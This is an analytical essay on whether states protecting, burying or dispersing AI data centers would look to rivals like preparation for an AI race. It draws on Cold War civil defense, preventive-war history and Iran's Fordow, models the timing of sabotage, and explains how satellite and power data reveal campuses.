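Outsiders have trouble telling why a large group of chips is being protected, because the same chips can serve customers or train a frontier model. Only a small reserve, such as a few racks in a hospital basement, is plainly harmless.

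### The suspicious interpretation

A state that wanted a decisive lead in AI would first have to stop its rivals from sabotaging the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, says such a state might try to bury its data centers deep underground. It estimates that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. A rival would reasonably wonder what could be worth so much delay and expense. The paper also warns that even rumors of hardening could cause fear, and it recommends formal understandings against hardening.

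Defenses can help an aggressor even though they are not weapons. As Jervis puts it, "Hitler as well as Maginot built a line of forts," referring to the French minister after whom France's border defenses were named. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. The forts would make it harder for France to stop Germany from expanding eastward. A hardened training campus could likewise weaken the threat of sabotage.

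A rival might worry even if it believed that the owner only wanted to keep out terrorists, because the defenses would still be there if a later government had other aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "type shift" for such a change in a state's intentions, which might also happen because dominance has come within the state's reach. Knowing why a state hardened its campus would therefore only partly reassure a rival.

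### How Americans interpreted Soviet shelters

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute about civil defense, the shelters, evacuation plans and other measures meant to protect people and industry in a war. In January 1976 Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, wrote that the Soviet Union's "meticulously planned civil defense" showed that it did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes the war he feared. The Soviet Union would evacuate its cities or shelter their residents, then destroy America's land-based missiles. The president could surrender, or retaliate knowing that American cities would be next. Surrender was very unlikely, but Nitze believed that even the possibility would make the Soviet Union bolder in smaller crises.

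That July, Nitze told Jimmy Carter, who was running for president, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, were among the advisers who objected. They said this was a worst case based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting.

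Government agencies also disagreed about the numbers. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares two studies from 1978. The CIA found that a worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens, but that a week of preparation could reduce casualties to the low tens of millions. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the United States could aim at the evacuees and kill some 50 million people. The value of Soviet preparations thus depended partly on American targeting.

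A secret review for Carter, the National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, set out three opinions on how civil defense affected deterrence. Some analysts thought the Soviet advantage in civil defense would encourage Moscow to take risks and undercut American confidence in a crisis. Others thought civil defense made no difference, because the destruction would be so great either way, and that it had never influenced a crisis decision. A third group feared it would give leaders on either side the illusion that they could limit the damage. The review described the much smaller American program as "insurance" in case deterrence failed, but it linked Soviet civil defense to a strategy for winning a nuclear war. Soviet doctrine gave some grounds for this distinction, but no one could have drawn it from the shelters alone.

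Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, notes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that Soviet claims not to be seeking military advantage had almost no effect on the American debate.

There is little sign that shelters made Soviet leaders bolder. In a 1972 exercise, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). This is only one man's recollection, and the exercise took place before much of the shelter building that alarmed Nitze.

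Later American intelligence suggests that the Soviet Union was expanding civil defense slowly rather than rushing to prepare for war. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimated that shelters could hold 11.2 percent of the urban population in 1984 and would hold 11.5 percent by 1994. Analysts had found no new civil defense initiatives in response to worsening relations after 1980, though they warned that their information was limited. The agencies still disagreed about what the program meant. Most thought Moscow believed it gave the Soviet Union an advantage, while the State Department saw no sign that Soviet leaders considered its contribution more than marginal.

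The Soviet civil defense program had a clearer effect on American policy. In his 1980 memo to Carter, *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski explained that a 1978 directive had revived the idea that defenses were part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part." He cited CIA studies suggesting that dispersing the Soviet population might save tens of millions of lives. The directive was one of several that changed American nuclear doctrine, and Brzezinski attributed the whole change mainly to the growth of Soviet forces, so civil defense was at most a contributing cause.

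The Soviet and American governments may also have seen strategy in each other's civil defense programs when domestic politics mostly drove them. Using archives from both countries, Geist (2014) found in *Armageddon Insurance* that domestic concerns shaped both programs, sometimes in direct contradiction to declared strategies. He attributes the results to institutions pursuing their own narrow interests. A company might likewise harden a data center because its insurer insisted or a local politician wanted the construction jobs, and foreign analysts might still see a national plan.

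A rival would have better grounds to worry about a well-protected AI training campus than Nitze had to worry about Soviet shelters. The shelters could not have prevented enormous losses, and the United States could have offset some of their effect by changing its targets. Protection for a training campus might prevent sabotage and allow the campus to produce a much more powerful AI system.

### Ordinary reasons to protect a data center

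After the data center attacks of 2026, the danger from drones, terrorists, fires, floods and storms is reason enough for an owner with no secret plan to want better protection.

The Carter review suggested judging civil defense like any other insurance, by how severe and how likely the damage would be and what protection costs. The same test works for a data center. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $38 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of an attack or accident that destroys a tenth of it. The expected loss is $38 million a year, or $190 million over five years. That could justify fences, spare equipment and some defense against drones, but not an extra $20 billion to put the campus underground. Building underground would pay off within five years only if the chance of losing the entire unprotected campus in that time were more than 50 percent, or more than 25 percent if lost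 business doubled the damage.

A government might still pay for hardening because it values the campus more than the owner does or fears a much stronger attacker. An American think tank has publicly proposed planning for strikes on Chinese data centers, which gives Chinese officials a defensive reason to build underground. American officials could then mistake the construction for preparation to race.

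### What the details of protection reveal

A protective measure is informative only if a state preparing to race would be much more or much less likely to take it than a state that only wanted protection. Suppose a rival initially sees a 10 percent chance that a state is preparing to race. The table uses invented probabilities to show how different measures should change that estimate.

| What the rival sees | Chance if the country is preparing to race | Chance if it only wants protection | Rival's new estimate |
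|---|---|---|---|
| Drone defenses at the large campuses | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| A small protected reserve for hospitals and banks | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| An announced training site, buried against heavy bombs | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| A similar site built in secret | 40% | 2% | 69% |

A rival can learn almost nothing from drone defenses, because nearly every country now has a reason to want them. Before 2026, perhaps only 20 percent of countries that just wanted protection would have built them, and seeing them would have raised the rival's estimate that a country was preparing for a race to 33 percent. The attacks have made modest hardening much less suspicious. Fear of strikes could also make burial less suspicious. If a country that only wanted protection became 30 percent likely to bury its training site and announce it, the rival would learn nothing from the work.

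The strength of the protection matters because states become suspicious when a neighbor builds more than it seems to need. When the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, heard in 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, he replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked what more weapons could be for. A rival might ask a similar question about a campus that could withstand the heaviest conventional bombs if the only known threat is drones. But Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. American officials may think it obvious that nobody needs to fear an American attack on a data center, while officials in Beijing disagree.

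Protecting a small reserve of compute for hospitals and banks would reassure a rival only slightly, since a state preparing to race would also want its hospitals to keep working. Leaving the largest training sites protected against drones but exposed to heavy weapons would be more reassuring, because a racing state would have a lot to lose by leaving them exposed. This resembles the arrangement Jervis thought best, in which a state can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down.

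Secrecy is harder to interpret than the table implies. An owner that fears an attack has good reason to hide the layout of its defenses and perhaps even the site's location. A secret site is more worrying than a known site with secret defenses. Announcing a project helps because other governments can ask questions and compare the answers with what they see. But a state preparing to race can also make reassuring announcements. Rivals may also care more about an announcement's timing than its content. In 1978 the CIA considered publishing a study of Soviet civil defense. Its memo *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* predicted that Soviet leaders would mainly wonder why Washington had published the study during arms talks.

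Growth in a country's training capacity is weak evidence by itself that it is preparing for a race, because the largest campuses are growing quickly for commercial reasons. A change in what the country protects would be stronger evidence. If the protected share of its training chips rose from 5 to 50 percent in two years while the data centers that served customers stayed exposed, fear of terrorism would not easily explain the choice.

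Dispersing compute may attract less suspicion than burying it, even when it protects just as well against sabotage. Developers already spread training over several sites because they cannot get enough power at one, so a rival would struggle to tell whether they were doing it for electricity or to survive an attack.

### How the United States and China interpret each other's construction

Public evidence about how the two governments interpret each other's AI construction is sparse and mostly indirect. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's 2025 study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The study found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials think the same way about data centers, they may see a company's decision to fortify a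 campus as Washington's decision.

American statements could encourage China to read hardening as preparation for a race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for highly advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and would not wait for it to succeed, though this is an American prediction, not a Chinese assessment. As for how Americans would read Chinese hardening, CNAS judges China's pursuit of AGI to be messy, but that judgment is about Chinese policy and doesn't address what a Chinese data center inside a mountain would mean.

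Neither government has publicly stated a view, but one or both may have formed one. For example, American agencies' 1986 assessment of Soviet shelters stayed secret for 25 years.

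## Is the period of building protected compute the most dangerous?

Protection takes time to build, and a rival that suspects an owner of preparing to race might attack before the work is finished. Strategists use the term "window of vulnerability" for a limited period in which an attack can still succeed. If protection will end that period, it gives a rival a reason to attack sooner, even though it will make the owner safer once it is finished.

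Under the earlier test, a preventive attack is worthwhile if *s* × π × *L* is greater than *K*. If *s* is 0.3, π is 0.1, *L* is 1,000 and *K* is 20, attacking now averts an expected loss of 30 units and incurs a loss of 20, for a net gain of 10.

The rival could instead wait a year to learn whether the threat is real, and attack only if it is. There is a 10% chance that the threat is real, in which case the rival would lose 20 by attacking but avert a loss of 300. Otherwise it would not attack and would lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × (300 − 20), or 28, so the rival waits.

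Now suppose the owner will finish protecting its compute within the year, cutting *s* to 0.05. A later attack would avert a loss of only 50, so waiting is worth 0.1 × (50 − 20), or 3. Attacking now is still worth 10, so the rival attacks, even though it thinks the threat is probably not real.

| | Attack now | Wait a year | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection planned | 10 | 28 | Wait |
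| Protection ready within a year | 10 | 3 | Attack now |
| Protection already in place | −15 | 3 | Wait |

The example assumes that the shift in power does not arrive during the year of waiting. If the threat is real, the shift could come within that year and make an attack useless. Without protection, waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of this, given a real threat, is above 64 percent.

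Construction makes waiting worse for the rival but doesn't change the value of attacking now. By waiting, the rival may avoid a needless attack, which saves it *K* × (1 − π), or 18 units on average. But it loses π × *L* times the fall in *s*, which is 25 units when *s* drops from 0.3 to 0.05. The rival attacks now rather than waiting only if a year's construction cuts *s* by more than 0.18.

The attacker also has to think that attacking now is better than doing nothing. If a 10 percent risk of catastrophe raises *K* to 100, attacking now is worth −70, whatever the construction schedule. An open attack on American or Chinese campuses is probably worse than doing nothing for this reason.

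A closing window of opportunity is more likely to prompt sabotage because sabotage costs less. In the earlier example, sabotage averted 2 percent of the loss at a cost of 1 unit. Acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.9, so an attacker would wait. If better security will soon reduce the loss averted to 0.2 percent, waiting is worth only 0.1, which makes acting now the better choice. An owner that announces a major security upgrade should therefore expect more sabotage attempts before the upgrade is complete.

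### Do states attack before a window closes?

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow considered this question for military advantages in general in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) and concluded that states seldom use them. Germany, for example, passed up an excellent opportunity to attack France in 1905, when France's ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution.

Levy objects in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that Lebow looked more at states that already had an advantage than at states that feared losing one. This matters here because a strong state that expects to stay strong has no reason to rush into an attack.

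Fear of decline has contributed to several wars. Levy's *Preventive War* gives the example of Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Pacific fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, its naval base in Manchuria. In 1914, Germany's leaders feared that Russia would finish reforming its army and modernizing its railways by 1917, and that Germany could then no longer win a war against Russia and France together.

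But Levy could think of no war for which the preventive motive was enough by itself. Japan and Russia, for example, were also rivals for control of Korea and Manchuria. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, later examined wars since 1648 and found that rising and leading powers seldom fought mainly for security and far more often for standing. His data did not support the theory that shifts in power between leading states cause wars.

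The state doing the building sometimes worries about this window too. Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion from 1897, warned of a "danger zone" in which the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. German leaders feared a repeat of 1807, when Britain attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. The British admiral John Fisher did suggest attacking the German fleet, but King Edward VII dismissed the idea. Britain could safely wait because it could build warships faster than Germany.

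Levy expects states with fewer alternatives to preventive war, such as new allies or an arms buildup, to have stronger reasons for it. If China started burying its data centers, the United States could respond by building more of its own, which would somewhat reduce its incentive to attack. China would have more trouble outbuilding the United States, so by Levy's reasoning it would have a stronger incentive to attack if the United States started burying its data centers.

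The United States passed up a much larger opportunity for preventive war when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, among others, set out a logic for such a war in those years. It attributes American restraint mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Political incentives may also favor waiting because, as Levy points out, leaders face the political consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

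### Iran's "zone of immunity"

Iran's nuclear program is the closest precedent, because its rivals worried specifically about Iran hardening and dispersing it. In late 2011 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, said that within about nine months nobody could do anything practical about the program. According to the Washington Institute, he said Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by making the program more redundant and spreading it over "many more sites". Iran was also preparing to enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

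*Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes how Israel signaled in 2011 and 2012 that it might attack before Iran's program became too resilient. American officials feared a regional war. Israel did not attack, but Barak later described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans for a strike fell through (Los Angeles Times, *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned*, 2015). Each plan failed for a different reason, so Israel may have come closer to attacking than the outcome suggests.

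In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in, bombing Fordow with weapons designed for deeply buried targets. Barak's deadline had applied to what Israel could do alone. Burying a site can protect it from one attacker while leaving it vulnerable to another with heavier weapons, or to the same attacker a decade later.

American officials used a closing-window argument again to justify the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was building a "conventional shield" of missiles and drones, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House deploys Marco Rubio to clarify messaging about Iran conflict*. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, said Iran would eventually be able to retaliate so heavily that no one could act against its nuclear program. In May, Rubio said destroying Iran's ability to build this shield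 had been the purpose "from Day 1", according to KVNU's *Rubio says operation in Iran is over*.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the administration gave several reasons for the war. Rubio also argued that Iran would retaliate against American forces if anyone attacked it, so more Americans would die if the United States waited. President Trump said Iranian missiles would soon be able to reach the United States, but Michigan Public (2026) found no public American intelligence to support this. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* adds that Trump presented no evidence that Iran was taking steps to rebuild its nuclear program.

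Still, a government that chose war thought the argument good enough to use in public, at least against a country without nuclear weapons.

### The American window of vulnerability

Around 1980, many Americans believed they were living through such a window. They feared Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos, years before the United States could deploy better-protected ones. Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981), which also noted that no Soviet authority had endorsed the idea.

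The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), appointed by Reagan and led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American missile silos. But it concluded that their near-term vulnerability was "not a sufficiently dominant part of the overall problem" to require immediate measures such as new silos or missile defenses.

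The commission reasoned that the Soviet Union could not catch both the silos and the bomber bases by surprise. If it timed its warheads to reach both at once, American bombers would have time to take off after the first launches. If it launched all its missiles at once, those from nearby submarines would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the rest reached the silos, and the United States could fire its land-based missiles in that interval. Most American submarines would survive in any case.

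The commission therefore proposed putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos while engineers developed a smaller, harder-to-destroy missile for the early 1990s. *Notes and Comment* (1983), in *The New Yorker*, complained that the commission had erased the problem instead of solving it. That was a little unfair, since the commission had explained why an enemy could not exploit the weakness.

Soviet archives later showed that the window had never existed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* reports that American intelligence had greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which could not have carried out a successful first strike. Moscow's decision not to attack is therefore weak evidence of how a state behaves when it has a real opportunity. The episode is better evidence that governments can misjudge windows, and a rival might just as easily misjudge how soon a protected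 campus will be ready.

The commission reasoned that exposed silos mattered less because other forces would survive. By the same reasoning, a few linked sites with spare chips could make the building period safer. Long before an underground campus opened, they would reduce what an attack on the largest campuses could achieve.

### How long protection takes to build

The length of the window depends heavily on the kind of protection. These are rough peacetime estimates.

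| Project | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Basic drone defenses at an existing campus | Months |
| Spare large transformers | Often two years or more |
| An ordinary new campus | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| Several ordinary campuses, built at the same time | As long as the slowest one |
| An underground campus | Roughly 3 to 18 years |

The last figure is three to five times the build time for an ordinary campus, a multiplier taken from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Nobody has buried a gigawatt of AI chips, so the estimate is untested.

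Smaller projects suggest that the lower half of the range is possible. The United States began digging its command center under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1961 and had it working in 1966. Iran took about five years to build Fordow. Both needed far less electricity and cooling than a frontier AI campus. In 1983, the Scowcroft Commission did not think the United States could deploy MX missiles deep underground before the end of the decade.

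Dispersal is much quicker than building underground, especially for American developers that already have several campuses and software for training across them. Its benefits also arrive gradually, as each new site opens. An underground campus gives no protection until it holds working chips, so *s* could stay the same for years and then fall suddenly.

AI compute may also grow faster than anyone can protect it. An underground copy of Colossus 2 would have only about 55 percent of the power that Epoch AI expects the largest site to have by 2028. If most chips were still above ground when the copy opened, the opportunity to attack would have shrunk but not ended.

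A rival that wanted to attack before the bunker was finished would have to choose between the existing campuses and the construction site. Destroying the campuses would set back training but let the owner finish the bunker, while attacking the construction site would delay protection without interrupting current training. Israel did not face this choice when it bombed the Osirak reactor before it operated, nor did Ukraine when it hit Sberbank's data center before it opened, because each had a single main site to attack.

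The owner can also make the construction site a poor target by installing the chips last. Servers and networks account for most of a campus's cost, so an attack on an empty site would destroy less than a third of the planned investment, though it could still undo years of digging.

### Can the owner shorten the danger?

Adding protection in phases can remove the reason to attack early. Suppose the owner in the example spreads its protection over two years, so that *s* falls from 0.3 to 0.15 in the first year and to 0.05 in the second. At the start, waiting a year is worth 0.1 × (150 − 20), or 13, more than the 10 from attacking. A year later, an attack on mere suspicion would avert an expected loss of 15 but cause the attacker a loss of 20, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

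This works only if the rival expects to learn something. If a year's wait has just a 50 percent chance of revealing whether the threat is real, waiting is worth 6.5 and the rival attacks at once. Phasing also leaves the campuses exposed to everyone else for longer. The owner could address this by first building defenses against cheap drones, which would stop terrorists but hardly change what a major power could do.

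Building faster helps if the owner can finish before a rival has time to notice, decide and prepare. That may be possible for basic defenses or for linking existing sites, but not for a bunker. If the rival has time to attack, building faster makes *s* fall more each year. Levy also argues that a rapid shift in power leaves a threatened state less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation, which makes a military response more likely.

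Secrecy hides the window only until someone discovers the project. American, British and French leaders publicly revealed Fordow in September 2009, more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there. Discovery can also make the builder look guilty. If discovery raises π from 0.1 to 0.3 while protection is still a year from completion, attacking now is worth 70 units and waiting only 9, and the advantage of attacking at once grows from 7 units to 61.

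If both countries build protected compute at the same time, each still has exposed campuses that the other could destroy in retaliation. Suppose this adds 15 to *K*. Attacking now is then worth −5 in the original example, so neither side hurries to attack. But a country that finished first could attack without fearing that loss, so the slower builder would be in the greatest danger just after its rival finished.

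When both countries build protected compute at the same time, each also has a shrinking period in which to attack before the other's compute is protected. Levy suggests that two states can each have a motive for preventive war when they judge the trend in power differently. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 may be an example, since France feared Prussia's rise while Prussia worried about French army reforms. American and Chinese officials could similarly misjudge each other's construction, with each side expecting the other to gain power.

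### Would it be safer to move faster?

In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster, more open race and raises a similar question about AGI itself. She compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Moving faster lowers the total risk of an attack only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If each year of uncertainty carries a 2 percent chance of an attack, the total risk is 26 percent over 15 years but only 10 percent over five. If moving faster triples the yearly risk to 6 percent, the total over five years is 27 percent, about the same as over 15 years at the slower pace.

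Kreps recommends speed, but her proposals also include tracking compute, auditing hardware and using energy consumption to verify what developers are doing. She assumes governments can follow their rivals' progress through published tests, the scale of training and other signs, even if the models remain secret. She also hopes AGI will help governments simulate a crisis and foresee how a rival might interpret their actions.

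Miles Brundage's chapter gives reasons to think that speed would raise the yearly risk. Companies that once held new models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is right, the period of uncertainty is already short, and moving faster could not shorten it much.

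Kreps acknowledges that openness is hard to arrange, because a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that does not. She also accepts that errors by AI systems could compound through a chain of decisions and lead to escalation. A forecasting system might also give a government a correct prediction that an attack would succeed.

Better information prevents attacks based on false alarms but makes attacks more likely when the threat is real, a further drawback for a state with something to hide. In the example, waiting was worth 28 because the rival would attack once it learned that the threat was real. AGI's arrival would not necessarily end the danger either, since its first owner might attack to keep a monopoly, as Burdette and Demelash warn.

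Following Kreps's advice during construction would mean building quickly while letting rivals see what each stage protects. This might help an owner with no plan to race reassure them, but it would also show them exactly when their opportunity to attack will end.

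## Do satellite images and power data provide targets or reassurance?

Rivals can see much of what an AI developer builds, even if the developer doesn't want them to. Epoch AI compiles its figures on large data centers mostly from public sources and publishes its method. A hostile government can use this information to choose targets, and a nervous one can use it to help check that its rival is not secretly building something bigger.

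### How outsiders measure a campus

A search usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. If that source names only a county, Epoch's researchers scan free, low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land and then buy sharper ones. Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Repeated images show when builders clear the land, add roofs and finish work. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running.

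Cooling equipment can also be used to estimate a site's size, because its capacity has to match the heat from the chips. Epoch estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then multiplies by the number of units and adjusts for heat from other equipment. One Google building in Nebraska has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. Epoch estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

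Chips are harder to identify from outside. Epoch usually infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened, so its estimates of compute are less certain than its estimates of power.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch could check its model's estimates against other figures, they were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

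Such errors hardly matter to a government looking for a secret site as large as the largest campuses. A site that Epoch puts at 200 megawatts might really have 400, but that is still less than a third of Colossus 2's power. The errors matter more in a close race. An error by a factor of 1.4, which is not unusual in Epoch's estimates, equals about five months of growth in the largest site's power. Two rivals a few months apart could therefore look equal in satellite images, or appear in the wrong order.

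### Which sites outsiders miss

Epoch's database covers a little under half of the world's AI compute and focuses on big sites. Many data centers below 100 megawatts attract no publicity but could together hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

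Permits reveal plans that don't appear in satellite images. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often publish the applications, some of which include blueprints. Many other countries publish less, so outsiders can probably learn more about future American campuses than about future Chinese ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection gets harder as data centers shrink.

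| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The satellite evidence comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A steady 10-megawatt load also stands out in a utility's electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to see those records, but it can use satellites without anyone's permission.

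These results apply to owners who are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest of these would have less than 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, so an owner would need 15 of the largest to match it. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 15 stayed hidden would be about 0.5 percent.

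Chip sales provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers could trace the owners of all but about a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. A secret project that held all the untraced chips would still have been smaller than Colossus 2 is now. That limit has probably risen, since chipmakers have sold many more chips in 2026.

### Capacity is easier to see than use

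A satellite image can show roughly how much computing a campus could do, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Outsiders may not even know which company uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google DeepMind as the user, but marks that identification as "speculative".

Monthly electricity totals also do little to distinguish training from inference. The two need similar amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centers affect power networks. Over hours, training looks like a large, steady industrial load, but a training campus can drop from nearly full power to between 20 and 25 percent and recover within seconds. Inference varies more randomly. A meter at the site could record that difference, but a satellite could not.

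### The observability objection to MAIM

MAIM can deter a bid for AI dominance only if rivals recognize the bid in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that they can.

Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and they would have to watch at least a dozen developers in the United States alone, some with several sites. A spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal the technology too, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt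 to overtake it.

Arnold thinks China has the easier task for now because American companies guard their secrets poorly. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which helps American analysts, but Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answer MAIM's critics at RAND, by saying that the race itself is to blame. To improve visibility, they propose verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. They think governments will not rush to accept such measures without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

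They are probably right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but their plan depends more on good observation than the alternatives do. A country that follows RAND's Rideout strategy, which relies on resilience, can misjudge a rival's progress without attacking anyone. In the earlier calculation, sabotage had to work more than 71 percent of the time. If rivals were 90 percent likely to act on a bid they noticed and 90 percent likely to succeed, they would have to notice more than 88 percent of bids in time. Satellites might detect new gigawatt campuses that reliably, but not a new algorithm running in an existing building.

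### Missed projects and false alarms

A government may miss a secret project until it is too late to respond, or it may attack for nothing because it sees a project where none exists. Western intelligence agencies made both kinds of error about Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they missed most of its secret program to enrich uranium. In 2002, partly because they remembered that failure, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs, and the two countries invaded the next year.

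Monitoring can make an attack more or less likely, depending on how worried the government was beforehand. Suppose, as in the first example of preventive attack, that a government attacks if it thinks the chance of a decisive threat is above 7 percent. Good monitoring detects 90 percent of real projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent rivals. Poor monitoring detects 60 percent and wrongly flags 20 percent. The table shows how likely the government is to attack.

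| Government's initial estimate that a secret project exists | No monitoring | Good monitoring | Poor monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 14% | 22% |
| 10% | Always | 18% | 24% |
| 15% | Always | 22% | Always |

Monitoring can prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on how likely a government already thinks it is that its rival has a secret project. A government that starts with an estimate of 10 percent would attack without any evidence. Good monitoring usually raises no alarm, which lowers the estimate to about 1 percent and prevents the attack. A government that starts at 5 percent would not otherwise attack, but an alarm raises its estimate to 32 percent, so it does. About two-thirds of the attacks that follow such alarms would hit a rival with no secret project.

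Poor monitoring is least useful to the most frightened government. If that government puts the chance of what it fears at 15 percent and the monitoring finds nothing, its estimate falls only to 8 percent, which is still high enough for it to attack.

If a 10 percent risk of catastrophe raised the threshold to 33 percent, as in the earlier example, the government that started at 5 percent would hold back even after an alarm from good monitoring.

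Checking a second, independent source also helps. If it is as good as the first, a second alarm raises the estimate from 32 to 81 percent, while no alarm brings it back down to 5 percent. A government with secure nuclear forces usually has time to check, but one that fears the sudden progress Arnold describes may not wait.

### How the same data help an attacker

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller recognizes that openness about AI development may make rivals less suspicious but also tends to make them better able to attack. He lists concealment among the ways to make an attack look less likely to succeed.

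Secrecy would do little to protect the largest campuses. A rival needs to find each one only once, but reassuring that rival requires regular updates, because last year's images cannot show what a country has built since. An owner who tries to hide a gigawatt campus would therefore probably lose the chance to reassure rivals without gaining much safety. Secrecy about details such as the layout of power and cooling systems is easier to justify, because those details would help an attacker much more than they would help anyone judge the size of the country's AI program.

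Dispersing or burying compute changes this balance. Moderate dispersal can protect a country's compute without hiding how much it has. For example, spreading Colossus 2's power over twelve sites of about 100 megawatts would make each site a less valuable target, and satellites could still see them all. Spreading it over 125 sites of 10 megawatts would put each site near the limit of reliable detection.

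Even moderate dispersal makes it harder to judge what data centers are being used for. Twelve data centers serving customers separately look the same from above as twelve working together on one training run, because the fiber between them is usually underground. A rival counting large campuses might conclude that no big training run was possible when one had already begun.

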